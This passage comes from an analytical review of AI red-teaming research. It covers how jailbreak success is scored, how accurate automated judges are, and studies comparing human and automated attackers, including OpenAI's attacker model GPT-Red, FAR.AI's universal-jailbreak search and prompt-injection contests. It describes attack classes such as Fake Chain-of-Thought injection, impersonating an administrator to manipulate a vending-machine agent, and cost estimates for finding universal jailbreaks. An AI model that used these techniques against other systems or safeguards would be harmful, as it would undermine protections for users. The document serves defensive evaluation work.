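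Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs about as much computation as the model uses, and access to its internals. Anthropic's probe suggests that this access can partly replace computation. If the main model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, its activations should contain some trace of the decoded request, and the probe can read them with almost no extra computation. The theorem doesn't apply to such a probe. Experiments are needed to find out whether the probe recognises the request, and Karne's results with softly worded requests are a reason not to assume that it will.

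### Attackers with limited time, skill and accounts

The usual reply to these proofs is that real attackers have limited resources. A proof that a successful attack exists doesn't show that anyone will find it before running out of time, money or patience, so a defence that can be beaten in principle can still be worth using.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each attempt and the company closes an account after five failed attempts. The attacker will get through eventually, but each account gives only a 4.9% chance, so it will take about 20 accounts on average. This assumes that the company notices the failed attempts. Somebody acting on impulse may well give up before succeeding. Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

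The limits on attackers also vary. Attackers need less skill once someone has found a universal jailbreak they can copy, and less time if software makes the attempts for them. Disguises can also limit attackers by making the model's answers worse, as they did with Claude Opus 4, but Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research indicating that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

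Timm and colleagues also use the rule of three to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak when their own test found none. They assume the attacker draws jailbreaks at random from the study's pool, tries each on eight requests, and tests only the promising ones further. If a universal jailbreak exists, they estimate with 95% confidence that finding one this way would cost at least $14,200. That would deter many people, but not a well-funded group. The estimate covers only the price of using the model, so the real cost would be higher if the provider closed the attacker's accounts. An attacker who knows which techniques tend to work could spend much less than one who draws at random.

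## How accurate automated scoring is when checked against people

Nearly every attack success rate in a large test comes from an automated scorer. The results don't show which verdicts are wrong, so researchers measure a scorer's errors by comparing its verdicts with people's judgements of the same replies.

### How a scorer reaches a verdict

Suppose the homework chatbot must not write students' essays, and a student asks for one. The chatbot replies "I can't write your essay, but here's a plan" and supplies a thesis, eight topic sentences and the evidence for each.

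The simplest scorer is a keyword rule, which counts an attack as successful unless the reply begins with a stock refusal. In this example, it finds "I can't" and records a failure. Early jailbreak studies often used such rules because they cost almost nothing to run and always give the same answer for the same reply. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that they can also count a failed attack as a success, because a reply can avoid refusing without giving any useful help.

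A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, includes a language model trained to decide whether a reply is an instance of a given harmful behaviour. The training examples largely determine whether such a classifier counts the essay plan as an essay.

The third kind of scorer is a general-purpose language model that applies a written rubric. A school that wants to know if the chatbot follows instructions could reasonably use a rubric based on whether the chatbot wrote the essay, which it didn't. A school worried about cheating could just as reasonably score how much work the student still has to do, which is very little. Both verdicts are correct, so a more capable language model wouldn't remove the disagreement.

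Some rubrics break the judgement into steps. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each.

### Why validation studies disagree

Mu compared six published scorers on two collections of replies that people had labelled, using the same language model for all five scorers that needed one. JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first collection and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%. A scorer from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second collection, but a scorer that always answered "failed" would have agreed on 78%, because 257 of the 330 replies were failed attacks. Over a third of the replies it marked as successful were actually failed attacks.

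JADES introduced the first collection, but the second came from a rival scorer's paper, so testing JADES on its own data can't fully explain the result. The replies came from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compared four scorers with human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. Half of the replies in the main comparison were harmful, so guessing would have been right half the time, and many of the scorers did little better. HarmBench's classifier matched human labels on 88.3% of Mu's first collection, but in this study it matched them on only 45% of one model's replies to undisguised requests.

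Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the replies. To save labour, people labelled only replies that a version of StrongReject had already flagged, and they judged 1,437 of those 6,642 to be harmful. This selection removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score, and kept harmless replies that one scorer had already wrongly flagged. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to hard cases, not to a whole test. It still matters because the successes a suite reports are the replies its scorer flagged. A vote among scorers might not help, since all four tended to make the same mistake on some requests.

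### How FAR.AI checked its scorer

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to rate how far each reply complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. They counted an attack as successful only if all three ratings reached their thresholds.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies. They counted a reply as a success for the attacker only if it gave specific, usable guidance on the original request. A reply that opened with a refusal still counted if the help followed, so the essay plan might well count under a similar rule. The scorer's verdicts matched the final labels on 89.0% of replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

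| | Failed attacks wrongly flagged | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| **By domain** | | |
| Biological | 0 of 20 (0.0%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 (0.0%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (26.9%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) |
| **By model** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 (0.0%) | none to miss |
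| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | none to miss |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

Some of these groups are small. The zero for biology rests on 20 replies, and its 95% confidence interval runs up to 16.1%.

FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if the scorer marks it successful on at least 75% of a domain's requests. If the scorer's misses in biology were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and not qualify. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have undercounted the jailbreaks it found.

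These error rates were higher before a second round of labelling. Reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled the 84 replies on which the scorer and the first human labels disagreed. They reversed 18 of the human labels, including all five that had recorded a successful attack on GPT-5.5. Nobody rechecked the other 516 replies, where the scorer and a person may have made the same mistake, so the second round could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

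### Correcting the observed rate

People found no successful attacks in the GPT-5.5 sample, but the automated scorer marked two in 100 as successful. When real successes are rare, false alarms can make up most of the reported rate.

Suppose a scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, and 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful replies and about 30 of the 990 harmless ones. The reported rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%. In general:

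*observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)*

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

*true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)*

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models.

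In this example, false alarms and misses cancel out when the attacks' true success rate is 23%. The scorer overstates their success below that rate and understates it above. With FAR.AI's overall error rates, the errors cancel out at about 9%. The same scorer can therefore make a well-defended model look weaker than it is and a badly defended one look stronger.

The correction needs accurate error rates, especially when successes are rare. The 95% confidence interval for FAR.AI's false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. If its scorer gave a success rate of 3.9%, the true rate could be from zero to 3.7%, even if the scorer's recall were known exactly.

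More human labels narrow the range. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, about 200 labels produce a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. They suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of reply contributes most to the uncertainty. When successful attacks are rare, that usually means harmless replies, because the false-positive rate affects the result more.

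### The MLCommons results

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, shows how hard it can be to apply the correction. Its 264 requests cover eleven categories of harm. To choose them, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts on twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models. They then shortlisted the 75 prompts in each category that the most models had handled safely. Two reviewers picked 24 from each shortlist, favouring short, clear requests that were easy to disguise.

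The results exclude one of the twelve attacks because of a limitation found in the scorer. Disguising the requests with the other eleven raised the share of unsafe replies across the eight open-weight models from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for weapons capable of mass harm, from 3.65% to 17.85%. Attacks based on role-play and templates drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, compared with less than 15% for those that encoded the request or altered its text characters.

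The scorer first checks for a refusal and decodes the reply if necessary. It then rates the reply from 0 to 2 on each of the rubric's two scales, acceptance of the harmful act and usable help. In most categories, a reply that gets a 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

Maple and colleagues compared the scorer with human labels on 859 replies. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had tuned it to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, which tends to cause more false alarms, and no other version they tried balanced the two kinds of error better.

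Those error rates can't be correct for the benchmark as a whole. A scorer with a false-positive rate of 37.9% and a recall of 83.6% would flag at least 37.9% of replies even if all were safe, but this one flagged only 18.65% of replies to the disguised requests. The correction formula gives impossible true rates of unsafe replies: −59% for the plain requests and −42% for the disguised ones.

The scorer's false-positive rate in the benchmark itself must therefore have been much lower, at most about 11% on plain requests and 19% on disguised ones, assuming it flagged unsafe replies more often than safe ones. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than typical benchmark replies. They came from only 15 requests and included none from two of the attacks.

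It is therefore unknown how much of the 7.57-percentage-point rise is real. Maple and colleagues note that replies to disguised requests are harder to judge, so false alarms may have risen along with unsafe replies.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, looked safer under attack, perhaps partly because the scorer failed to decode some of their harmful replies. The three smaller models became less safe, with an average rise of about 21 points.

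### When the scorer treats models differently

MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, which removes scoring errors that affect all models equally. But a scorer's error rates can differ from one model to another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against two systems and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the scorer detects 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The reported rates alone would therefore make the second system look less safe.

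Correcting both systems' results with one shared pair of error rates can make the comparison between them worse. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using a language model to judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. In one subject, the judge was much better at assessing one model's answers than the other's, and the shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. The same arithmetic applies to scoring jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a scorer's accuracy separately for each target model and each kind of attack, which requires human labels for each.

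### Attackers that learn from the scorer

False alarms can also mislead an automated attacker that learns from the scorer's verdicts. In the example with a 1% true rate, about 30 of the 39 flagged replies were harmless, so more than three quarters of the attacker's rewards would come from mistakes. If the essay scorer tends to mistake long replies with headings for essays, the attacker will learn to ask for headings, and its measured success rate will rise even if the chatbot never writes an essay.

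These errors can make an attack look successful when the attacker has learned nothing. An attack called Best-of-N tries many slightly altered versions of a request and counts as a success if the scorer flags any reply as harmful, so each harmless reply is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for how many flagged replies people had judged harmless. They recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

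The evidence is less clear for attacks that improve step by step. People did not consistently find the replies more harmful as these attacks progressed, but the scorers' ratings didn't consistently rise either, so the attacks may have made little progress of any kind.

### How far people agree

Human labels contain errors too. At MLCommons, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies. Their agreement on whether a reply was unsafe was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but it was only 0.54 on whether the reply treated the harm as acceptable and 0.63 on how much it helped. Reviewers can differ on these last two ratings and still reach the same verdict, because a 2 on either is enough to make a reply unsafe. Each of the other 819 replies was labelled by only one person, so there is no direct measure of how consistent those labels are.

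At FAR.AI, two people labelled a fifth of the replies, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement. None of the labellers was an expert in the weapons involved. They judged whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to check, but not whether it was correct.

Studies also give their labellers different instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had labellers judge the model's willingness to comply, so a reply could count as harmful even if the instructions in it would not work. A scorer built to measure usable help would disagree with the labellers on such replies and appear less accurate, even if it measured usable help perfectly.

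### Scoring the request and the reply separately

A scorer can correctly mark a response as compliant even when the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from an earlier jailbreak study. Under OpenAI's policy, one was clearly forbidden, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

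*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the request and the reply separately. The three work at Scale AI, which tests models for developers. Its graders rate the request before they read the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious and a harmless answer can make a malicious question look innocent. They then rate the reply by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. For example, a user given working code only has to direct it at a target, but one given an explanation of the attack still has to write the code.

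The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. When a model supplies a working tool that scans for weaknesses, Scale AI treats the failure as critical if the request identified a victim, but only as medium if the user meant to examine their own code. Graders score the conversation as a whole, since several partial answers can add up to a working tool. They ignore cover stories and score what the user actually asked for. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, which matters in cybersecurity because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

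A rubric can also account for what people could find without the model. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, developed rubrics with law-enforcement experts for testing whether models help with fraud. One part measures whether the user could use the reply directly in a fraud, and the other measures whether the model gathered the information better than a basic web search would.

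## Direct comparisons of human and automated attackers

A fair comparison of human and automated attackers would give both the same model, goals, information and time, and score their attacks the same way. The main comparisons published since 2025 each fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and their results seem to contradict each other. People did better in one, software did better by a wide margin in another, and in a third the best results came from a person who chose attacks for software to run.

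### A crowd against a single search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with static or weak automated attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the 12.

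Both people and software attacked several of the defences. Over 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which they planted instructions meant to hijack an AI agent while it did office chores such as managing a calendar. After each submission, contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions and revise their attack. The software was a search program in which one language model wrote variations on earlier attacks and another rated how close each had come to working. The program kept a varied set of promising attacks for the next round, and could query the agent up to 800 times in each scenario.

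The human contestants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a model, a defence, a task and a harmful goal. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that companies can't yet rely on automated methods alone.

This result compares hundreds of people with one run of one program. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best contestant succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the search beat the other two contestants. Contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others, so even this comparison with individual contestants is rough.

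A crowd can break every scenario even if most of its members usually fail. Suppose each of 100 people has a 5% chance of breaking a scenario (these numbers are invented). If their chances are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will break it. Running the search more than once would help in the same way. If a second run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, the two runs together would succeed in about 90%. The gain would be smaller if some scenarios are hard for the search on every run, but Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and think more runs would help significantly.

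In the same contest, only 0.0% to 2.4% of people's submissions against a defence called MELON succeeded, depending on the model. The 100% is therefore what a large crowd can achieve with many tries, and a company that hires one tester for a week should expect much less.

Four of the 12 defences were detector models, which check text for planted instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search got past three of them in at least 90% of scenarios and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. The search received each detector's confidence score as feedback, which a real attacker might not. Contestants also got past the detectors, hundreds of times in all. PIGuard was the hardest to get past, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

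Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. Their results are only indirect evidence about output classifiers like Anthropic's, because the detectors they tested mainly screened inputs, and at least three of the four were small models trained on known attacks.

### An attacker that learns from its opponents

The search used an off-the-shelf language model to write its attacks. OpenAI instead trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, a form of *self-play* in which the attacker and a group of defending models train against each other.

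In each round, a defender gets an ordinary task, such as answering a question with the help of a web search, and GPT-Red gets a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red may change only what a real attacker could plausibly control, for example the text of one search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automated checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in both models, so each faces a slightly better opponent in later rounds.

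In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, as Perez and colleagues' attacker had in 2022. Wallace and colleagues found that a varied group of defenders reduced this problem, because a trick that beats one may fail on another. Their attacker learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. The final training run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

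OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the automated attacker GPT-Red with people in a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models from the same family as the target.

The human attacks came from a contest that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. They could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging,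 and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. In all, 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

It is unclear what OpenAI's 13% measures, because OpenAI calls it a share of scenarios while Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate. If it meant that nobody succeeded in 87% of the scenarios, people would have done far worse against GPT-5.1 than against the contest's models in general. Dziemian and colleagues later built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks, taking at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, so contestants must have broken at least 298 of the 533 possible pairings, or 56%. The 13% is therefore probably how often a typical human attack worked, not the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, although GPT-5.1 may also have been harder to attack than most of the models.

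In the same study, GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The 71-point gap between GPT-Red and people therefore comes partly from testing drafts on the target and partly from training. Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, giving both the same tools. The two models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

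### A live target and a stronger defender

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

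The automated attacker achieved all three goals against the live agent. In the price attack, it posed as a trusted administrator. The trial shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, even when the attacker doesn't know exactly how that system is built. But the trial involved only one agent, and because no human attacker had the same three goals, it can't show whether a person would have needed more or less time. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said in July 2026 that new safeguards were being tested.

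OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models more resistant to attack, and used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model instead of hiding instructions in a document. OpenAI reports that on its hardest test of these attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the copy of the contest, GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, but fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. None of the original human attacks worked on GPT-5.6.

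These improvements are large, but most of the tests used the attacker that had helped train the defender. The falling success rate could therefore mean that the defender has become stronger in general or only against that attacker. To help tell these apart, Wallace and colleagues kept some scenarios and types of attack out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the test, which is much better than earlier models but well short of what the 0.05% figure suggests. The human attacks were a fixed set written against older models, so they don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against a person who could adapt to it. A new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

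### A person choosing from the software's own list

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI measured how much a person's judgement adds by comparing 1,000 random combinations of attack techniques with 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer, who chose techniques that tend to work in practice. Both sets drew on the same toolkit of 67 techniques, which includes basic ways of presenting a harmful request, disguises, supporting material and follow-up messages. Each set covered the toolkit's 23 basic strategies about evenly.

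Software then tested all 1,500 combinations against four models, starting with eight requests in each of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking. If a combination worked on at least half of a domain's requests, the software tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those, the software tried it on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it met FAR.AI's 75% threshold in at least one domain.

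| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert had half as many tries. On Grok 4.5, the expert found about six times as many working combinations, but the share that worked was twelve times as high. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was almost 26 times as high. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. All these counts may be somewhat low, since FAR.AI's scorer misses some successful attacks.

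The expert mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Timm and colleagues compared average success rates for Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains. The domains where random attacks did best were nearly always those where the expert's did best, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical order). This suggests that developers can use random tests to find where a model is weak, even if the tests greatly underestimate how weak it is. The result is poor evidence about human creativity, though, because the expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques as the software and could not invent new ones.

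Random choice is also a weak baseline. Much of the expert's advantage came from repeatedly including a few effective techniques and leaving out those that did nothing or made an attack worse. Software that learns from its results, like PyRIT's adaptive scan, might close much of that gap without an expert.

The random search was already cheap, costing an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second estimate accounts for many of the jailbreaks being near-copies and for the cost of confirming that one works reliably. In the domains where random search found any, this estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These figures leave out the labour of building FAR.AI's toolkit, and Timm and colleagues give no comparable figure for the expert's search, so readers can't tell from the study whether the expert was worth the money.

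The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need the most care because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which would have cost too much to run against so many requests. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The two zeros therefore show that these models resist known techniques in fixed combinations, but not whether an expert would beat software against them if both could adapt.

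### What users do when nobody assigns them a method

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from Crucible, a free site where the security company Dreadnode sets challenges such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string. Users chose their own methods. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

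The logs don't record whether a person or a script sent each message, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They grouped each user's messages into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. Simple rules labelled the clearest cases, such as treating more than 40 messages in a minute as automated and sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual. A trained classifier then picked out less obvious cases for two language models to label. The final count was 868 automated sessions out of 19,823. This number is puzzling, because a session was supposed to count as automated if either model flagged it, and one model alone had flagged 881.

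The rules for labelling sessions as manual or automated may favour automation. Someone who gives up after three messages counts as a manual failure, whereas very few people are labelled automated unless they send many messages. A short script that succeeds at once may also count as manual, which would favour manual attacks. Mulla and colleagues think that, overall, they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

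The users also differed in more than their methods. People who can write a script to attack a chatbot probably know more about security than the average visitor, and they have shown they are willing to persist. The median user sent only 18 messages, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. On the other hand, people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automated efforts probably went disproportionately to hard challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is. Nobody can tell the net effect without assigning users to methods at random.

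People were also involved in the attacks counted as automated. Of the 347 cases in which a user automated some of the work on a challenge, 187 were hybrids that also included manual sessions. The hybrids succeeded in 63.1% of cases, and the fully automated attacks in 76.9%. A person had written or at least started every script, so Crucible mainly compares people who used software with people who didn't.

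Automated efforts averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Mulla and colleagues give these as averages per session, but the totals only add up if they are averages for one user's whole effort on one challenge. On that reading, the 347 automated efforts produced about three quarters of all the attempts on the site. They needed roughly 680 attempts for each challenge solved, while manual efforts needed about 17. People working by hand therefore solved about 40 times as many challenges per attempt, although the difficulty of the challenges probably explains some of that.

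Mulla and colleagues also report that successful manual efforts were faster than automated ones, but their figures conflict. They give median solving times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly eight, yet describe manual work as 5.2 times faster. They give a manual solving time of 167 minutes for one challenge that, according to their table, nobody solved by hand. For another, they say manual users finished 6.7 times faster, but the averages in the table show them taking hundreds of times longer. Medians and averages can favour different methods, but these figures are too inconsistent to support any conclusion about speed.

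### Why the results disagree

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same sort of thing and do so accurately. They liken a careless comparison to a medical study that compares one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. The four studies of attackers differ from one another at least as much as those two survival rates do.

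| Study | Human side | Automated side | What the rate counts | Human result | Automated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Over 500 contestants, pooled | One run of a search program | Scenarios with at least one success | 100% | 69% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Attacks from an earlier contest | A model trained to attack | Scenarios, or an average over attacks | 13% | 84% |
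| Timm and colleagues | One expert choosing techniques | Random choice of techniques | Combinations that are universal jailbreaks | 77.0% on Grok 4.5 | 6.3% on Grok 4.5 |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand | Users who automated some work | Challenges solved by a user | 47.6% | 69.5% |

Much of the difference between the two studies' results for human attackers comes from how they count success. Nasr and colleagues count a success by any one person as a success for the whole group, while OpenAI's human figure is probably an average over all attacks, most of which failed. If the two studies had swapped methods, people would have scored in the low single figures against a defence like MELON, and probably well above 13% against GPT-5.1. Counting attempts instead of scenarios can have a similar effect, and it reverses the result in Crucible, where automated attacks have the higher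 success rate per challenge but manual attacks have the higher rate per attempt.

Time and feedback are harder to equalise. Nasr and colleagues point out that a program can make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, so matching the number of attempts doesn't match the effort. Matching hours or money would be fairer for a company choosing between human and automated attackers, but none of these studies does so. Contestants in both prompt-injection contests saw how the agent reacted to their attacks. GPT-Red received the same feedback, and during training it often also received the target's probability of producing each word, which people would struggle to use even if they had it.

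The automated attackers were very different from each other. One chose at random, another searched using a general-purpose model, and GPT-Red had been trained by making more attacks than any person could. They differ too much to support a general claim that software attacks better than people, or that people attack better than software.

An attacker's measured success also depends on the target model. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 71% to 100% of scenarios when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, but only 47% to 81% when it was GPT-5 Mini. Running a larger share of the tests on GPT-5 Mini would have lowered the search's overall success rate, even with the search unchanged. Similarly, FAR.AI's expert appeared highly effective against Grok 4.5 and ineffective against Claude Fable 5.

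Some of the disagreement reflects when the studies were done. In 2024, Scale AI released *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, with a dataset of 537 jailbreaks that people carried out over several messages. The human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. But each automated attack was limited to one message, so people had longer conversations as well as their own ingenuity. Automated tools can now carry on conversations too. By July 2026, even GPT-5.5 without special training roughly matched the human attacks in OpenAI's comparison.

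The studies suggest that a trained automated attacker now beats the typical human attack when the goal is clear and the attacker can practise on the target. It is still unclear whether it would beat the best individual human, or a crowd of 500 with the same access, because nobody has reported comparing GPT-Red with either. FAR.AI's results also suggest that it is worth asking an experienced person which attacks to run before trying a million random ones.

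### Whether only people find new attacks

A common argument for keeping people involved is that software can only recombine existing techniques. In 2024, OpenAI described automated attackers as prone to repeating familiar strategies. Nasr and colleagues' search seems to fit that description. It used many codes, languages, formats and disguises, but on a quick inspection they noticed no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet.

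GPT-Red is a counterexample. An early version found a class of attack OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", in which the target treats the attacker's text as its own private reasoning. Simpler attacks appeared early in training, and this one emerged later, as the defenders were improving. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

People also found this kind of attack. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) independently describe it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, where it succeeded about 60% of the time on models that resisted ordinary attacks almost completely. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this work and call the discoveries concurrent. GPT-Red therefore shows that software can find a class of attack new to its developers, but not that it can find one that people could not.

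The human researchers also proposed an explanation for why their attack worked. A model receives the user's messages, web pages and its own reasoning as one stream of text, with labels that mark where each part came from. Ye and colleagues argue that the model identifies who is speaking more by the style of the text than by those labels. When they rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Their theory also covers older attacks that imitate a user or a system message, so the new class seems closely related to known ones.

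GPT-Red's examples let OpenAI train GPT-5.6 on large numbers of successful attacks without knowing exactly why they worked. Ye and colleagues warn that a model trained on examples may only memorise the patterns it has seen. GPT-5.6's weaker results on unfamiliar kinds of attack are consistent with this warning, though they don't prove it. The theory from Ye and colleagues helps with defence in a different way, by pointing to the underlying fault, which is that models don't reliably track where text came from.

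GPT-Red's training also could not reward some kinds of discovery, because people chose its goals, decided where it could insert text and wrote the checks that defined success. Wallace and colleagues say that it isn't better than people at everything, and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. The tester who heard GPT-4o imitate the user's voice had found a failure that nobody had set as a goal. An attacker trained to steal data would have received no reward for finding it.

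## Adversarial trials of classifiers

Anthropic has repeatedly paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers. These trials are among the best public evidence of how well a classifier withstands determined attackers. Their results are easy to misquote because the trials tested several systems under different rules.

### The invited bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype first, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack it over two months through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. They estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Rewards reached $15,000 and depended on how many questions the method worked on.

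An automated scorer graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the average of a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the defence was designed. They also learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could revise and resubmit a report once.

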